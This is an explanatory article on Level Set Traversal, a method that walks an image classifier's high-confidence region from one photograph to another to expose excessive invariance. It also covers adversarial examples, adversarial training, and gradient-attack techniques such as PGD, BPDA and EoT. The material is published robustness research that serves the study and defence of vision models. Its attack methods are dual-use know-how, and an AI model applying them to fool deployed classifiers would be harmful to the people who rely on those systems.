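# Walking along a classifier's confidence contours to find adversarial and unusual inputs

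## Confidence contours and the two ways a classifier can be wrong

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list. Its makers usually judge it by how often the most probable class matches the label a person would give. One can also fix an output and look for the images that produce it. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, using a photograph of a goose and ResNet-50, a widely used neural network for images. They changed the photograph in small steps until it looked to people like a Scottish terrier. The network gave "goose" a very high probability for the final image and for the images on the way to it.

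ResNet-50 classifies both photographs correctly before any change. *Exploring Blind Spots of Vision Models*, a set of slides from the same group, gives probabilities of 0.997 for "goose" and 0 for "Scottish terrier" on the first photograph, and 0 and 1.0 on the second. Yet close to the terrier photograph is another picture of a terrier that the network classifies as a goose, and small steps lead there from the real goose without a serious drop in the probability of "goose".

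### Images as points, confidence as height

ImageNet is a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The common networks for it take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of d = 150,528 dimensions, so changing an image moves the point. For CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of 32 × 32 images in ten classes, d is 3,072.

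The last layer of the network produces one unbounded number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities by giving class j the value exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all N classes. These values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Confidence* here means the softmax value for a class. The formula doesn't guarantee that a network with confidence 0.9 is right nine times in ten. A class with confidence above one half is always the network's prediction, because no other class can have more, but with 1,000 classes the predicted class may have a confidence much lower than one half.

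Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For an image with label y, this loss is −log f_y(x), where f_y(x) is the confidence for class y. The loss is about 0.003 at a confidence of 0.997, 0.69 at 0.5 and 6.9 at 0.001. Training keeps the images fixed, whereas the methods discussed here keep the weights fixed and change the pixels. They use the *input gradient*, the list of d partial derivatives that give how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. Since the gradient of −log f is −∇f/f, the gradient of the loss points exactly opposite to the gradient of the confidence, so a method can use either one to find the directions that leave the confidence unchanged.

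### Contours and high-confidence regions

For a class j and a confidence value p, the *contour* at p is the set of all images x with f_j(x) = p, and the *high-confidence region* at p is the set of all images with f_j(x) ≥ p. Mathematicians call these the level set and the superlevel set. On a hiking map, the 500-metre contour line joins the points at exactly that height, and the corresponding region is all the ground at 500 metres or higher.

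The gradient of f is perpendicular to the contour at each point. Let γ(t) be any differentiable curve that stays on the contour. Then f(γ(t)) = p for every t, so its derivative with respect to t is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative equals ∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t), the inner product of the gradient and the direction of travel. This inner product is therefore zero, so the gradient is at right angles to every such curve.

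The converse is only approximately true. For a small step of size ε in direction a,

f(x + εa) = f(x) + ε ∇f(x) · a + O(ε²‖a‖²).

If a is orthogonal to the gradient, the middle term disappears and confidence is unchanged to first order, but the last term remains. Consider the function g(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², whose contours are circles. At the point (1, 0) its value is 1. A step of 0.1 along the gradient leads to (1.1, 0) and a value of 1.21, whereas a step of 0.1 at right angles leads to (1, 0.1) and a value of 1.01. The second change is 21 times smaller than the first, but the point has still left the circle. A straight step from a curved contour generally leaves the contour, and many such steps can noticeably reduce confidence.

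Balasubramanian and colleagues prove the standard lemma that if a function of d variables is continuously differentiable and its gradient is non-zero everywhere on a contour, that contour is a smooth surface of d − 1 dimensions. The proof uses the implicit function theorem. At any point on the contour, at least one partial derivative is non-zero, and we can renumber the coordinates so that this one belongs to x₁. The theorem then guarantees that near the point the equation f(x) = p determines x₁ as a continuously differentiable function of x₂, …, x_d. We can therefore vary those d − 1 coordinates freely within a small neighbourhood and adjust x₁ to keep f(x) equal to p. For the ImageNet networks, this gives 150,527 independent directions along the contour and one across it.

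Both conditions of the lemma can fail. Where the gradient vanishes, a contour may take almost any form. The contour of x₁² + x₂² at the value 0 is a single point, that of x₁x₂ at 0 is a pair of crossing lines, and a constant function has a contour that fills the whole space. Softmax makes very small gradients common in practice. The gradient of f_j is

∇f_j = f_j Σ f_k (∇z_j − ∇z_k), summed over all classes k other than j,

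and at a confidence of 0.997 the weights f_k in that sum amount to only 0.003 together. The gradient is then short but still has a direction, which is all that the geometry needs, unless the computer rounds it to zero.

The other condition fails in networks that use rectified linear units (ReLUs), as ResNet-50 does. A ReLU passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero, so its derivative jumps at zero. These units divide the network's input space into regions, and within each region every logit has the form w · x + c, with a constant gradient w. Confidence still curves inside a region because softmax is applied to the logits. At the border between two regions the gradient can jump, so the lemma no longer applies, and the contour usually continues with a crease. These borders have no volume, so a walk in finite steps will almost never land exactly on one. But it will cross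 many of them, and a direction orthogonal to the gradient on one side may not be orthogonal to the gradient on the other.

A high-confidence region, by contrast, normally has all d dimensions. If f_j(x) is above p, continuity ensures that it stays above p throughout some small ball around x, which extends in every direction. The contour is only the surface of this region. A method that had to stay exactly on the surface would fail at its first straight step, but one that only has to keep the network's confidence high has some room to move.

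The dimension count alone does not show that a classifier is wrong. A perfect classifier, one that agreed with people about every image, would also have contours of d − 1 dimensions and solid high-confidence regions if its confidence varied smoothly. Balasubramanian and colleagues grant that the existence of contours means little by itself. Any fault would lie in which images a contour contains, for example if the contour for "goose" included a terrier.

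### Too sensitive and too invariant

The opposite fault of image classifiers is better known. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that a hardly perceptible perturbation, found by maximizing a network's prediction error, can make the network misclassify an image. The same perturbation could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data. The usual definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an *adversarial example* as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, for which the network gives the wrong output.

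To state both faults exactly one needs the label that people would give, which the literature calls the oracle and writes O(x). Write D(x) for the classifier's answer. For an original image x and a changed image x′, the definitions in Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, come down to this:

- Adversarial example: D(x′) ≠ D(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
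- Excessive invariance: D(x′) = D(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

In the first case the model responds to a change that is irrelevant to the task, and in the second it fails to respond to a change that matters. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input has no adversarial examples, because no perturbation can change its answer. Such a classifier is still useless, because it ignores every change, including those that matter.

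That classifier is oversimplified, but the same paper has a more informative example. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, in 500 dimensions. The classifier computes a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates and compares it with a threshold. It scores nearly 100% on ordinary test points because the ten missing coordinates rarely affect the answer. Increasing only those ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the computed distance, so the classifier still answers "inner", which is now wrong. A point on the outer sphere can also slide along that sphere until so much of its length lies in the ten missing coordinates that the computed distance falls below the threshold. The answer then switches to "inner", although the point is still on the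 outer sphere. Ignoring the ten coordinates causes both errors, and the starting point determines which one an attacker finds. An audit that looked only for adversarial examples would find no errors starting from points on the inner sphere.

The two errors suggest two kinds of movement. Most attacks that look for adversarial examples climb the gradient of the loss, while a search for excessive invariance moves at right angles to it. Balasubramanian and colleagues stress this contrast, which holds for small steps but does not divide all finished perturbations into two classes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, and that the correlation with the gradient weakened as the perturbations grew.

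The definitions also compare pairs of images, so the same picture can fall under both. The final image of the walk is a case of excessive invariance relative to the goose photograph, because people would change their label and the network does not. It is also an adversarial example relative to the terrier photograph it closely resembles, because a slight change to a correctly classified terrier has made the network answer "goose". *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out that, with no limit on the size of the change, any ordinary misclassified image of another class would count as an invariance example. A terrier that the network calls a goose is therefore weak evidence by itself. The walk provides stronger evidence because one can choose the two images in advance and because it supplies the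 images in between.

### From invertible networks to ordinary ones

It is difficult to find two different images with the same output in an ordinary network, because the network discards information at many layers and has no inverse. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fully invertible RevNet, which discards no information. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image. Some of the numbers in the list serve as the logits, and the rest, called "nuisance variables", play no part in the classification.

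Jacobsen and colleagues took the logits from one image and the nuisance variables from another, joined them, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image had the first image's logits by construction, but it looked like the second image. It should have looked like the first if the logits captured what makes something a goose. The researchers called this procedure metameric sampling, after metamers, which are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. On ImageNet, it produced visibly different pictures with identical outputs for all 1,000 classes. They attributed much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for separating the training classes but does not push it to use every feature relevant to the task once some of them suffice.

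This result is stronger than the goose and the terrier in one respect, because the entire output agrees, not just the confidence for one class. But few people use fully invertible networks, and a network that must carry all information to its last layer may behave differently from one that need not. The paper also includes a gradient-based attack on an ordinary ResNet, but the exact construction works only on invertible networks. Tramèr and colleagues later altered handwritten digits towards similar training images of another class, but this method is slow and suits only simple pictures. Balasubramanian and colleagues wanted a method that would work on standard networks, with natural photographs and for any pair of images. Their algorithm, Level Set Traversal (LST), needs only the input gradient.

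### Adversarial training and measures of distance

They applied it both to normally trained networks and to networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, the main defence against adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues formulate this defence as a problem with two layers:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and S for the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation of each training image. The method used in the 2017 paper, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image in the direction of the sign of the input gradient and brings it back into the permitted set after each step. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the loss stays low even on these worst cases. Usually S is an ℓ∞ ball, so no colour value may change by more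 than a fixed amount. The robust ImageNet models in the LST experiments were trained with a limit of 4/255, and the CIFAR-10 models with 8/255. The defence is only partial, as the best CIFAR-10 network in the 2017 paper kept an accuracy of 46% against the strongest attacks tested there. It also trains the network to give a constant answer inside a small ball but doesn't explicitly constrain the network far outside it, where a walk from a goose to a terrier takes place.

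To judge how closely the end of such a walk resembles the intended picture, Balasubramanian and colleagues use four measures:

- **RMSE**, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding colour values.
- **ℓ∞ distance** is the largest single difference. If one colour value out of 150,528 changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5 while the RMSE is only about 0.001.
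- **SSIM**, the Structural Similarity Index from *Image quality assessment* (2004), compares the structural information in two images. Identical images score 1, and higher means more alike.
- **LPIPS**, or Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares the activations that two images cause inside a trained network. As *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, explains the calculation, one scales the activations at several layers by learned weights, takes the differences, averages them over the image and adds up the layers. Lower means more alike.

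Of these measures, LPIPS has the strongest evidence that it tracks human judgement. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) tested such features on a large set of people's similarity judgements, and they beat older measures such as SSIM by wide margins. But the activations LPIPS compares come from a neural network, which in the LST experiments was the classifier AlexNet, and there is no obvious reason why that network should be free of the two faults described above. A low LPIPS distance is good evidence that two pictures look alike to people, and the evidence is stronger when the pixel measures agree.

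## How a walk along a contour works, step by step

A run of LST needs a trained network, a source image x_s with label y, and a target image x_t. The weights stay fixed. Starting from the source image, the algorithm goes through a short loop up to m times, and each pass moves the current image x a little closer to the target. The pseudocode of Balasubramanian and colleagues amounts to seven operations per pass:

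1. Take the difference to the target: Δx = x_t − x.
2. Compute the input gradient of the source-class loss: g = ∇ₓ CE(f(x), y), where CE is the cross-entropy.
3. Find how much of the difference lies along the gradient: c = (g · Δx) / ‖g‖².
4. Subtract that part and scale the rest: Δx⊥ = η(Δx − c g).
5. Update the restoring step, which starts at zero: x∥ ← clamp(x∥ − εg, −ε, ε).
6. Add both steps: x_new = x + Δx⊥ + x∥.
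7. If f_y(x_s) − f_y(x_new) > δ, stop and return x. Otherwise replace x with x_new and begin again.

The clamp in operation 5 works on each colour value separately. It replaces anything above ε with ε and anything below −ε with −ε.

Operations 3 and 4 produce the projected step, Δx − c g. It is orthogonal to the gradient because g · (Δx − c g) = g · Δx − c‖g‖², which is zero by the definition of c. Suppose an image has only two colour values, with Δx = (3, 4) and g = (0, 2). Then c = 8/4 = 2 and c g = (0, 4), which leaves (3, 0). The point can move toward its target along the first axis but not along the second, where moving would change the loss. In a real image, nearly every colour value affects the loss, so the subtraction changes the step slightly almost everywhere rather than leaving particular pixels fixed.

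The factor η makes each projected step a fixed fraction of the remaining difference. With η = 0.01, a colour value that is 0.5 away from its target, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by about 0.005, and one that is 0.05 away changes by about 0.0005. The limit on the restoring step stays at ε, so the restoring step can become larger than the projected step near the end of a walk.

| Setting | Role | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
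|---|---|---|---|
| η | scale of the projected step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ε | scale and limit of the restoring step | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| δ | largest permitted loss of confidence | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| m | maximum number of passes | 400 | 300 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues used these same values for all networks on a given dataset. One passage of their appendix gives 0.05 as the default for η, but the list of settings and the results for the default run both match 0.01.

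The stopping rule limits how far confidence can fall below that of the source image. On ImageNet the limit is 0.2, so a walk that starts at 0.997 may continue down to 0.797. The rule sets no upper limit, and an image that starts at 0.8 may climb to 0.95. LST therefore walks inside a high-confidence region, often near a contour but seldom exactly on it. If the source confidence is above 0.7, confidence stays above 0.5 throughout the walk, so the network still predicts the source class. If the source confidence is 0.4, it could fall to 0.2, and another of the 1,000 classes could then have a higher confidence. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that the drop in confidence rarely came close to the limit.

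When the rule does apply, it ends the walk and returns the last acceptable image without trying a shorter step. The pseudocode also doesn't keep colour values between 0 and 1, and both the subtraction in operation 4 and the restoring step can push a very dark or very bright value out of that range. Anyone who wants a displayable image has to clip the values and check the confidence again.

### Two versions of the restoring step

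The paper's prose and pseudocode describe the restoring step differently. The prose defines x∥ as clamp(εg, −ε, ε) and subtracts it, so that x_new = x + Δx⊥ − x∥. Since g is the gradient of the loss, both versions lower the loss and so raise confidence. But the prose presents its minus sign as a change to the line that adds the two steps. Someone who changed only that line of the pseudocode would reverse the restoring step and lower the classifier's confidence on every pass.

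The versions also differ in that the pseudocode keeps a running sum of gradients, while the step in the prose version depends only on the current gradient. The clamp in the prose version therefore matters only where a partial derivative exceeds 1 in size. If the partial derivative for one colour value stays at 0.01, the prose version changes that value by 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002 on every pass. The pseudocode changes it by 0.00002 on the first pass, 0.00004 on the second and 0.002 on the hundredth, where the change reaches its limit. From then on, the restoring step is a hundred times larger than in the prose version.

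In the prose, Balasubramanian and colleagues then add an exponential moving average to smooth out components that keep changing sign. It mixes each new restoring step with the earlier ones, whose weight shrinks over time. The paper doesn't give how fast it shrinks. The average isn't interchangeable with the running sum, because under a constant gradient the average settles at the size of a single step, while the sum grows until it reaches the clamp.

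Sadasivan, a co-author of the LST paper, reprinted the pseudocode and the prose with the same disagreement in his doctoral thesis, *Robustness, Detectability, and Data Privacy in AI* (2025). In the group's conference slides, Balasubramanian and colleagues listed only four operations in the loop (gradient, projection, update, confidence check) and left out the restoring step. Readers therefore can't tell from the published descriptions which version produced the published images, and anyone reimplementing the method should compare it with the group's released code. The exact size of the step may not matter much, since the final distance to the target hardly depended on ε in the group's own tests as long as ε was above zero.

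In every version, both steps use the same gradient. In the prose, the restoring step comes "after each step", but the formula adds both steps at once, using the gradient at the old image. The restoring step therefore can't respond to a drop in confidence until the next pass. Computing a second gradient at the new image would remove the delay but roughly double the computation.

### Why the target determines the path

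A walk along an ImageNet contour can go in any of 150,527 independent directions, and the network provides no basis for choosing among them. A gradient attack doesn't require this choice, because the loss has a single direction of steepest ascent.

The target settles it. Write p = Δx − c g for the projected difference before scaling, and let a be any other step orthogonal to g. The part that the projection removed, c g, is at right angles to both p and a, so Pythagoras gives

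‖Δx − a‖² = ‖Δx − p‖² + ‖p − a‖².

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if a = p. So x + p is the closest point to the target among all those reachable without a first-order change in confidence. For this reason, Balasubramanian and colleagues call the path unique once the target is fixed. This describes an ideal path of infinitely small steps, and in practice a different η gives a somewhat different path. But the loop isn't random, so two runs with the same settings should agree up to rounding. PGD, by contrast, usually starts from a random perturbation.

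The same rule can leave a walk with no direction to move in. If the contour is the unit circle, the current point is (1, 0) and the target is (3, 0), the whole difference lies along the gradient, so p is zero. The walk is right to stop here, because (1, 0) is the point on the circle closest to the target. But a more complicated contour may have points that are closer to the target than their neighbours but not the closest overall, and a walk can get stuck at one of them. So a walk that fails to reach its target doesn't prove that no route exists.

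### Drift

A projected step keeps confidence constant only to first order. For a step a orthogonal to g, the loss still changes by about ½ aᵀHa, where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at x.

The circular contours of x₁² + x₂² show how such changes add up. With this function as the loss, a tangent step of length 0.1 from the unit circle raises the loss from 1 to 1.01, as before. Each later tangent step is also at right angles to the radius where it starts, so by Pythagoras it adds another 0.01, and the errors don't cancel. Ten steps raise the loss to 1.10 and a hundred raise it to 2.

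Shorter steps reduce the drift but don't remove it. A hundred steps of length 0.01 cover the same distance as ten steps of length 0.1, but each short step adds only 0.0001 to the loss, for a total of 0.01. On the circle, the drift equals the distance walked times the step length, so cutting the drift to a tenth over the same distance takes ten times as many gradients.

A restoring step is cheaper. The gradient of this loss is twice the position vector, so subtracting ε times the gradient shrinks the radius by a factor of 1 − 2ε. Leaving out the clamp, one pass with a tangent step of 0.1 turns a squared radius of r² into

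(1 − 2ε)² r² + 0.01.

For r = 1 and ε = 0.0025, the squared radius is 1.000025 after one pass and about 1.0002 after ten, compared with 1.10 after ten passes without restoring steps. The inward movement is 0.005 per pass, a twentieth of the tangent step. If ε is slightly too small, say 0.002, the point drifts outward until its squared radius levels off at about 1.25. This happens because the gradient grows with the distance from the origin, so the inward movement increases until it balances the outward movement.

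A network's loss could in principle curve the other way, in which case a tangent step would raise confidence. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, however, this can't happen. The logits there are affine functions of the image and the cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss is a convex function of the image. A step orthogonal to the gradient of a convex function can raise the function or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. For a step that stays within the region, the rise in loss is to second order

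½ Σ f_k u_k², summed over all classes k other than y,

where u_k is the amount by which the step raises logit k relative to logit y. With only two classes the projection forces the single u_k to zero, so there is no drift inside a region. With 1,000 classes a step can raise one rival's logit and lower another's, in such proportions that their effects cancel to first order. The squares in the formula can't cancel. The change can go either way only when a step crosses into another region, where the gradient jumps. A long walk without a restoring step thus has a systematic tendency to lose confidence, at least as long as it spends most of its length inside such regions.

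### What happens as confidence approaches 1

The projected step doesn't depend on the length of the gradient. If g in the two-number example is (0, 0.002) instead of (0, 2), then c rises from 2 to 2,000, but c g is still (0, 4).

The length of the restoring step in the prose version depends on the length of the gradient. *CE-based white-box adversarial attacks will not work using super-fitting* (2022) traces the cross-entropy gradient back through the softmax to show how it can vanish. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is that class's confidence, with 1 subtracted if it is the labelled class. The other classes' confidences add up to 1 − f_y, where f_y is the labelled class's confidence. The restoring step is therefore about 167 times shorter at a confidence of 0.997 than at 0.5, if the logits respond to the pixels equally strongly and in the same proportions at both.

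This is mostly convenient, because the restoring step is weak when confidence hardly needs restoring and gets stronger as confidence falls. But the restoring step can't hold confidence arbitrarily close to 1. The drift formula contains each rival's confidence once, so the drift shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − f_y, while an unclamped restoring step lowers the loss by about ε‖g‖², which shrinks with the square of 1 − f_y. Very near 1 the drift is therefore stronger, and confidence falls until the two effects balance. The drift also depends on the square of the projected step, so the balance point moves closer to 1 as the walk nears its target and its steps get shorter.

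In the pseudocode version, only the additions to the running sum shrink. What the sum has already accumulated keeps pushing the image in an old direction until later gradients cancel it. The moving average avoids this because old steps fade from it.

Saturation also affects the stopping rule. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) describes attacks during which confidence jumps to nearly 100% within a couple of iterations and then stays flat while the logits keep growing. The reverse can happen on a walk, with the source class's logit lead shrinking while confidence barely changes. With two classes, a lead of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995, a lead of 5 gives 0.993, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Halving the lead from 10 to 5 therefore lowers confidence by less than 0.01. Images with almost equal confidence may thus differ greatly in the evidence the network computes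 for the source class.

### Rounding to zero

Exact arithmetic would always leave a gradient to follow, but computers round very small numbers to zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the values of λ at which e^(−λ) becomes exactly zero: 16.6 for 16-bit numbers, 103.3 for 32-bit numbers and 744.4 for 64-bit numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, a rival class whose logit is more than about 103 below the largest therefore has a confidence of exactly zero and drops out of the gradient.

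The direction can become wrong before that. Once the rivals' combined confidence falls below about 3 in 100 million, f_y rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Software that then computes f_y − 1 gets zero, although the rivals' confidences are still positive. The resulting gradient includes the rivals' logits but not the source class's, so it is no longer perpendicular to the contour.

Operation 3 can also fail, because it divides by ‖g‖². A 32-bit number can represent 10⁻²³ but not its square, so a gradient of that size can have a computed squared length of zero. Dividing zero by zero gives "not a number", which would carry through every later operation. The stopping rule wouldn't detect this, because any comparison with "not a number" counts as false. The pseudocode doesn't guard against this. A simple fix is to divide g by its largest component before projecting, which leaves the projection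 unchanged, and to skip the projection if every component is zero.

Such saturation has defeated gradient attacks several times. Carlini and Wagner observed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that when a network's softmax output was close enough to certainty, the 32-bit gradient rounded to zero and standard attacks failed. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) examined a small network with saturated internal units. More than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and for 97.9% of the images the entire gradient was zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two networks trained on voting data. These networks often gave one of their two classes a confidence of exactly 1. The paper attributes the zeros to the limits of floating-point arithmetic in PyTorch, the software library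 that the LST experiments also used.

A flat stretch is less of a problem for a walk than for an attack, which has no direction to follow if it starts there. A walk already has a direction, towards the target, and needs the gradient only to avoid losing confidence. Where the gradient is zero because confidence is almost exactly 1, the walk can usually step straight towards the target until confidence falls and the gradient reappears. This can fail if the network's confidence falls so abruptly that a single step crosses the whole slope. *SOAR* (2020), a paper on a training method meant to improve robustness, describes the extreme case. If a network is 100% confident on every input, its loss is zero where it is right and infinite where it is wrong, with no useful gradient in between. The stopping rule would end a walk that stepped over such an edge.

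The standard repair is to avoid the saturated softmax. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax, which makes the confidences less extreme and restores the gradient. With two classes, this changes the values attached to the contours but not their shape. With more classes, it also changes the relative weights of the rivals, so a step orthogonal to the new gradient may be slightly off the original contour. The log-odds, log((1 − f_y)/f_y), have exactly the same contours as f_y, so using them avoids this problem. They equal the log of the summed exponentials of the rivals' logits, minus the source class's logit, so software can compute them without first rounding f_y to 1. However, their gradient doesn't shrink as confidence approaches 1, so the restoring step would need a separate limit to prevent large corrections where none are needed.

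Switching to logits doesn't always help. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) tested a logit-based attack on two models trained to classify pictures of clothing, using the first 1,000 test images. The logit-based attack worked better than the original on one model and no better on the other.

### Masked gradients and restricted access

Saturation is one cause of *gradient masking*, which *Busting the Paper Ballot* defines as an incorrect estimate of a model's gradient during an attack. Masking makes the model appear more robust than it is, and it would make LST's results misleading in the same way. If confidence kept falling during a walk from goose to terrier because the projections used the wrong direction, the network would appear to respond properly to the change. A successful walk is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because anyone can check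 it by running the network on the final image and reading its confidence, without relying on the gradient.

Balasubramanian and colleagues say that LST works on networks without masked gradients, and they consider this to include nearly all commonly used vision models. Some classifiers, however, contain a step with no useful derivative, such as the JPEG compression mentioned in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026). Compression rounds many small changes away, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can apply the real compression when running the network forwards and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). During a walk, the approximate gradient may leave some unwanted movement across the contour, which the restoring step has to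 offset.

Other classifiers are random when they run, for example because they add noise to each input. The same image then gets a different confidence on every run, so only the average confidence has contours. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) estimates the gradient of that average from many random runs. The confidence check also needs averaging, or one unlucky run could end the walk too early. Balasubramanian and colleagues expect both techniques to often need considerably more iterations, and they didn't test LST on such models.

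Walking a contour of an ordinary network also requires *white-box* access, meaning access to the weights or some other way to obtain gradients. Someone who can only submit images and read confidences could estimate the gradient by changing one colour value at a time, but for an ImageNet network that takes 150,529 queries per gradient, or about 60 million for a walk of 400 steps. At a confidence of 0.997, each change would also shift the confidence only slightly, and a service that rounds its outputs could easily hide the difference.

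### What a walk costs

With white-box access, the walk needs only modest computation. Balasubramanian and colleagues timed LST with a ResNet-50 on a single RTX A5000 graphics card, processing 100 ImageNet images at once and averaging over five batches. LST took 101.8 seconds for 400 iterations and 52.0 seconds for 200. A 100-step PGD attack on the same network took 25.1 seconds. Both methods therefore take about a quarter of a second per iteration for the whole batch, and a full 400-iteration walk takes about one second per image.

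LST and PGD take similar amounts of time because passes through the network account for nearly all of it. Each iteration of either method needs one forward pass to obtain the loss and one backward pass to obtain the gradient. LST's projection adds two inner products and some subtraction. The confidence check in operation 7 needn't add a forward pass, because the next iteration starts from the same image and can reuse the result. At this speed, 1,000 source images with five targets each would take about 85 minutes.

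LST needs more computation than PGD in total only because it takes more steps. PGD typically looks for an error close to the starting image, whereas LST has to cover the distance between two unrelated photographs. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that LST usually needed 200 to 400 iterations to produce a near-copy of the target, and adversarially trained networks were towards the upper end of that range. After 10 iterations, the result still looked clearly different from the target. Needing so many iterations makes it hard to use LST images in adversarial training as PGD images are used, because each training image would need hundreds of gradient computations for every weight update.

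## How close the walk gets to its target image

A walk can't end exactly on its target photograph if the network classifies that photograph correctly and confidently. In the goose and terrier example, confidence for "goose" is 0 on the terrier photograph, so the stopping rule would reject it. The distance that remains at the end of the walk is an upper bound on the distance between the terrier photograph and the nearest image that the network calls a goose, because the walk may have missed closer images.

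Balasubramanian and colleagues measured this remaining difference on ImageNet for normally trained and adversarially trained versions of two networks, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. DeiT-S is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. For each network, they ran about 5,000 walks, using about 1,000 source images and five random targets from other classes for each source.

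The CIFAR-10 experiments used four WideResNets, which are ResNets with more channels per layer. One was trained normally, and the other three came from published work on robust training: TRADES by Zhang and colleagues, a method by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli that aims for a better balance between accuracy and robustness, and adversarial weight perturbation by Wu and colleagues. Each of the 1,000 source images had nine targets, one fixed image from each of the other classes.

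The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each distance between the final image and the target. Closer images have a higher SSIM and lower values on the other three measures.

| Dataset and network | RMSE | LPIPS | SSIM | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 ± 0.001 | 0.002 ± 0.004 | 0.990 ± 0.021 | 0.046 ± 0.020 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, robust | 0.029 ± 0.008 | 0.057 ± 0.037 | 0.915 ± 0.041 | 0.746 ± 0.124 |
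| ImageNet, DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 ± 0.002 | 0.024 ± 0.017 | 0.973 ± 0.024 | 0.116 ± 0.030 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S, robust | 0.046 ± 0.010 | 0.219 ± 0.068 | 0.898 ± 0.041 | 0.821 ± 0.117 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, normal | 0.020 ± 0.009 | 0.001 ± 0.004 | 0.985 ± 0.030 | 0.071 ± 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.109 ± 0.044 | 0.074 ± 0.037 | 0.742 ± 0.132 | 0.599 ± 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 0.113 ± 0.033 | 0.079 ± 0.043 | 0.717 ± 0.111 | 0.652 ± 0.117 |
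| CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues | 0.127 ± 0.032 | 0.090 ± 0.042 | 0.695 ± 0.105 | 0.653 ± 0.120 |

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. On that scale, an RMSE of 0.008 is about 2 levels, which is very hard to see. The normal DeiT-S comes within about 3 levels, the robust ResNet-50 within 7 and the robust DeiT-S within 12. For the three robust CIFAR-10 networks the error is between 28 and 32 levels.

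### Robust networks on ImageNet

Adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's RMSE by a factor of less than 4, to 0.029, but its ℓ∞ distance by a factor of 16, to 0.746. At least one colour value is therefore off by about three quarters of the whole range, but few values in a typical final image can be. With an RMSE of 0.029, the squared errors of all 150,528 colour values add up to about 127. An error of 0.746 contributes 0.56 to that sum, so at most about 230 values, or 0.15% of the total, could be that far off.

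Some increase in the ℓ∞ distance follows from the aim of adversarial training. If the robust network recognizes the terrier photograph and keeps that answer under every change of up to 4/255 per colour value, then an image it classifies as a goose must differ from the photograph by more than 4/255, or 0.016, in at least one colour value. A single value just beyond the limit would meet this requirement and add almost nothing to the RMSE, so the defence still allows a very close match by the other measures. The measured ℓ∞ distance is nearly 50 times the limit, so this argument explains only a small part of it.

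The number of passes may explain some of the rest. Walks on robust networks generally need more passes, but Balasubramanian and colleagues used 400 for all four ImageNet networks. More passes might have brought the robust networks' final images closer to their targets, but it is unknown by how much, because they varied the settings only on the normal ResNet-50.

The two robust networks also came from different research groups, which published them in 2020 and 2023, so the gap between them can't be attributed to architecture alone. The normal DeiT-S came almost as close to its targets as the normal ResNet-50, which suggests that the method does not depend on something specific to convolutional networks.

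### What remains visible of the source

For a visual check, Balasubramanian and colleagues chose one image each from the classes goose, Scottish terrier, meerkat, academic gown and cleaver, and walked from each image to each of the other four, which gave 20 final images per network. They judged the final images from both ResNet-50s to be almost indistinguishable from their targets. With the robust ResNet-50, they could sometimes make out traces of the source image, such as traces of the terrier in a meerkat made from it, but these were usually hard to see.

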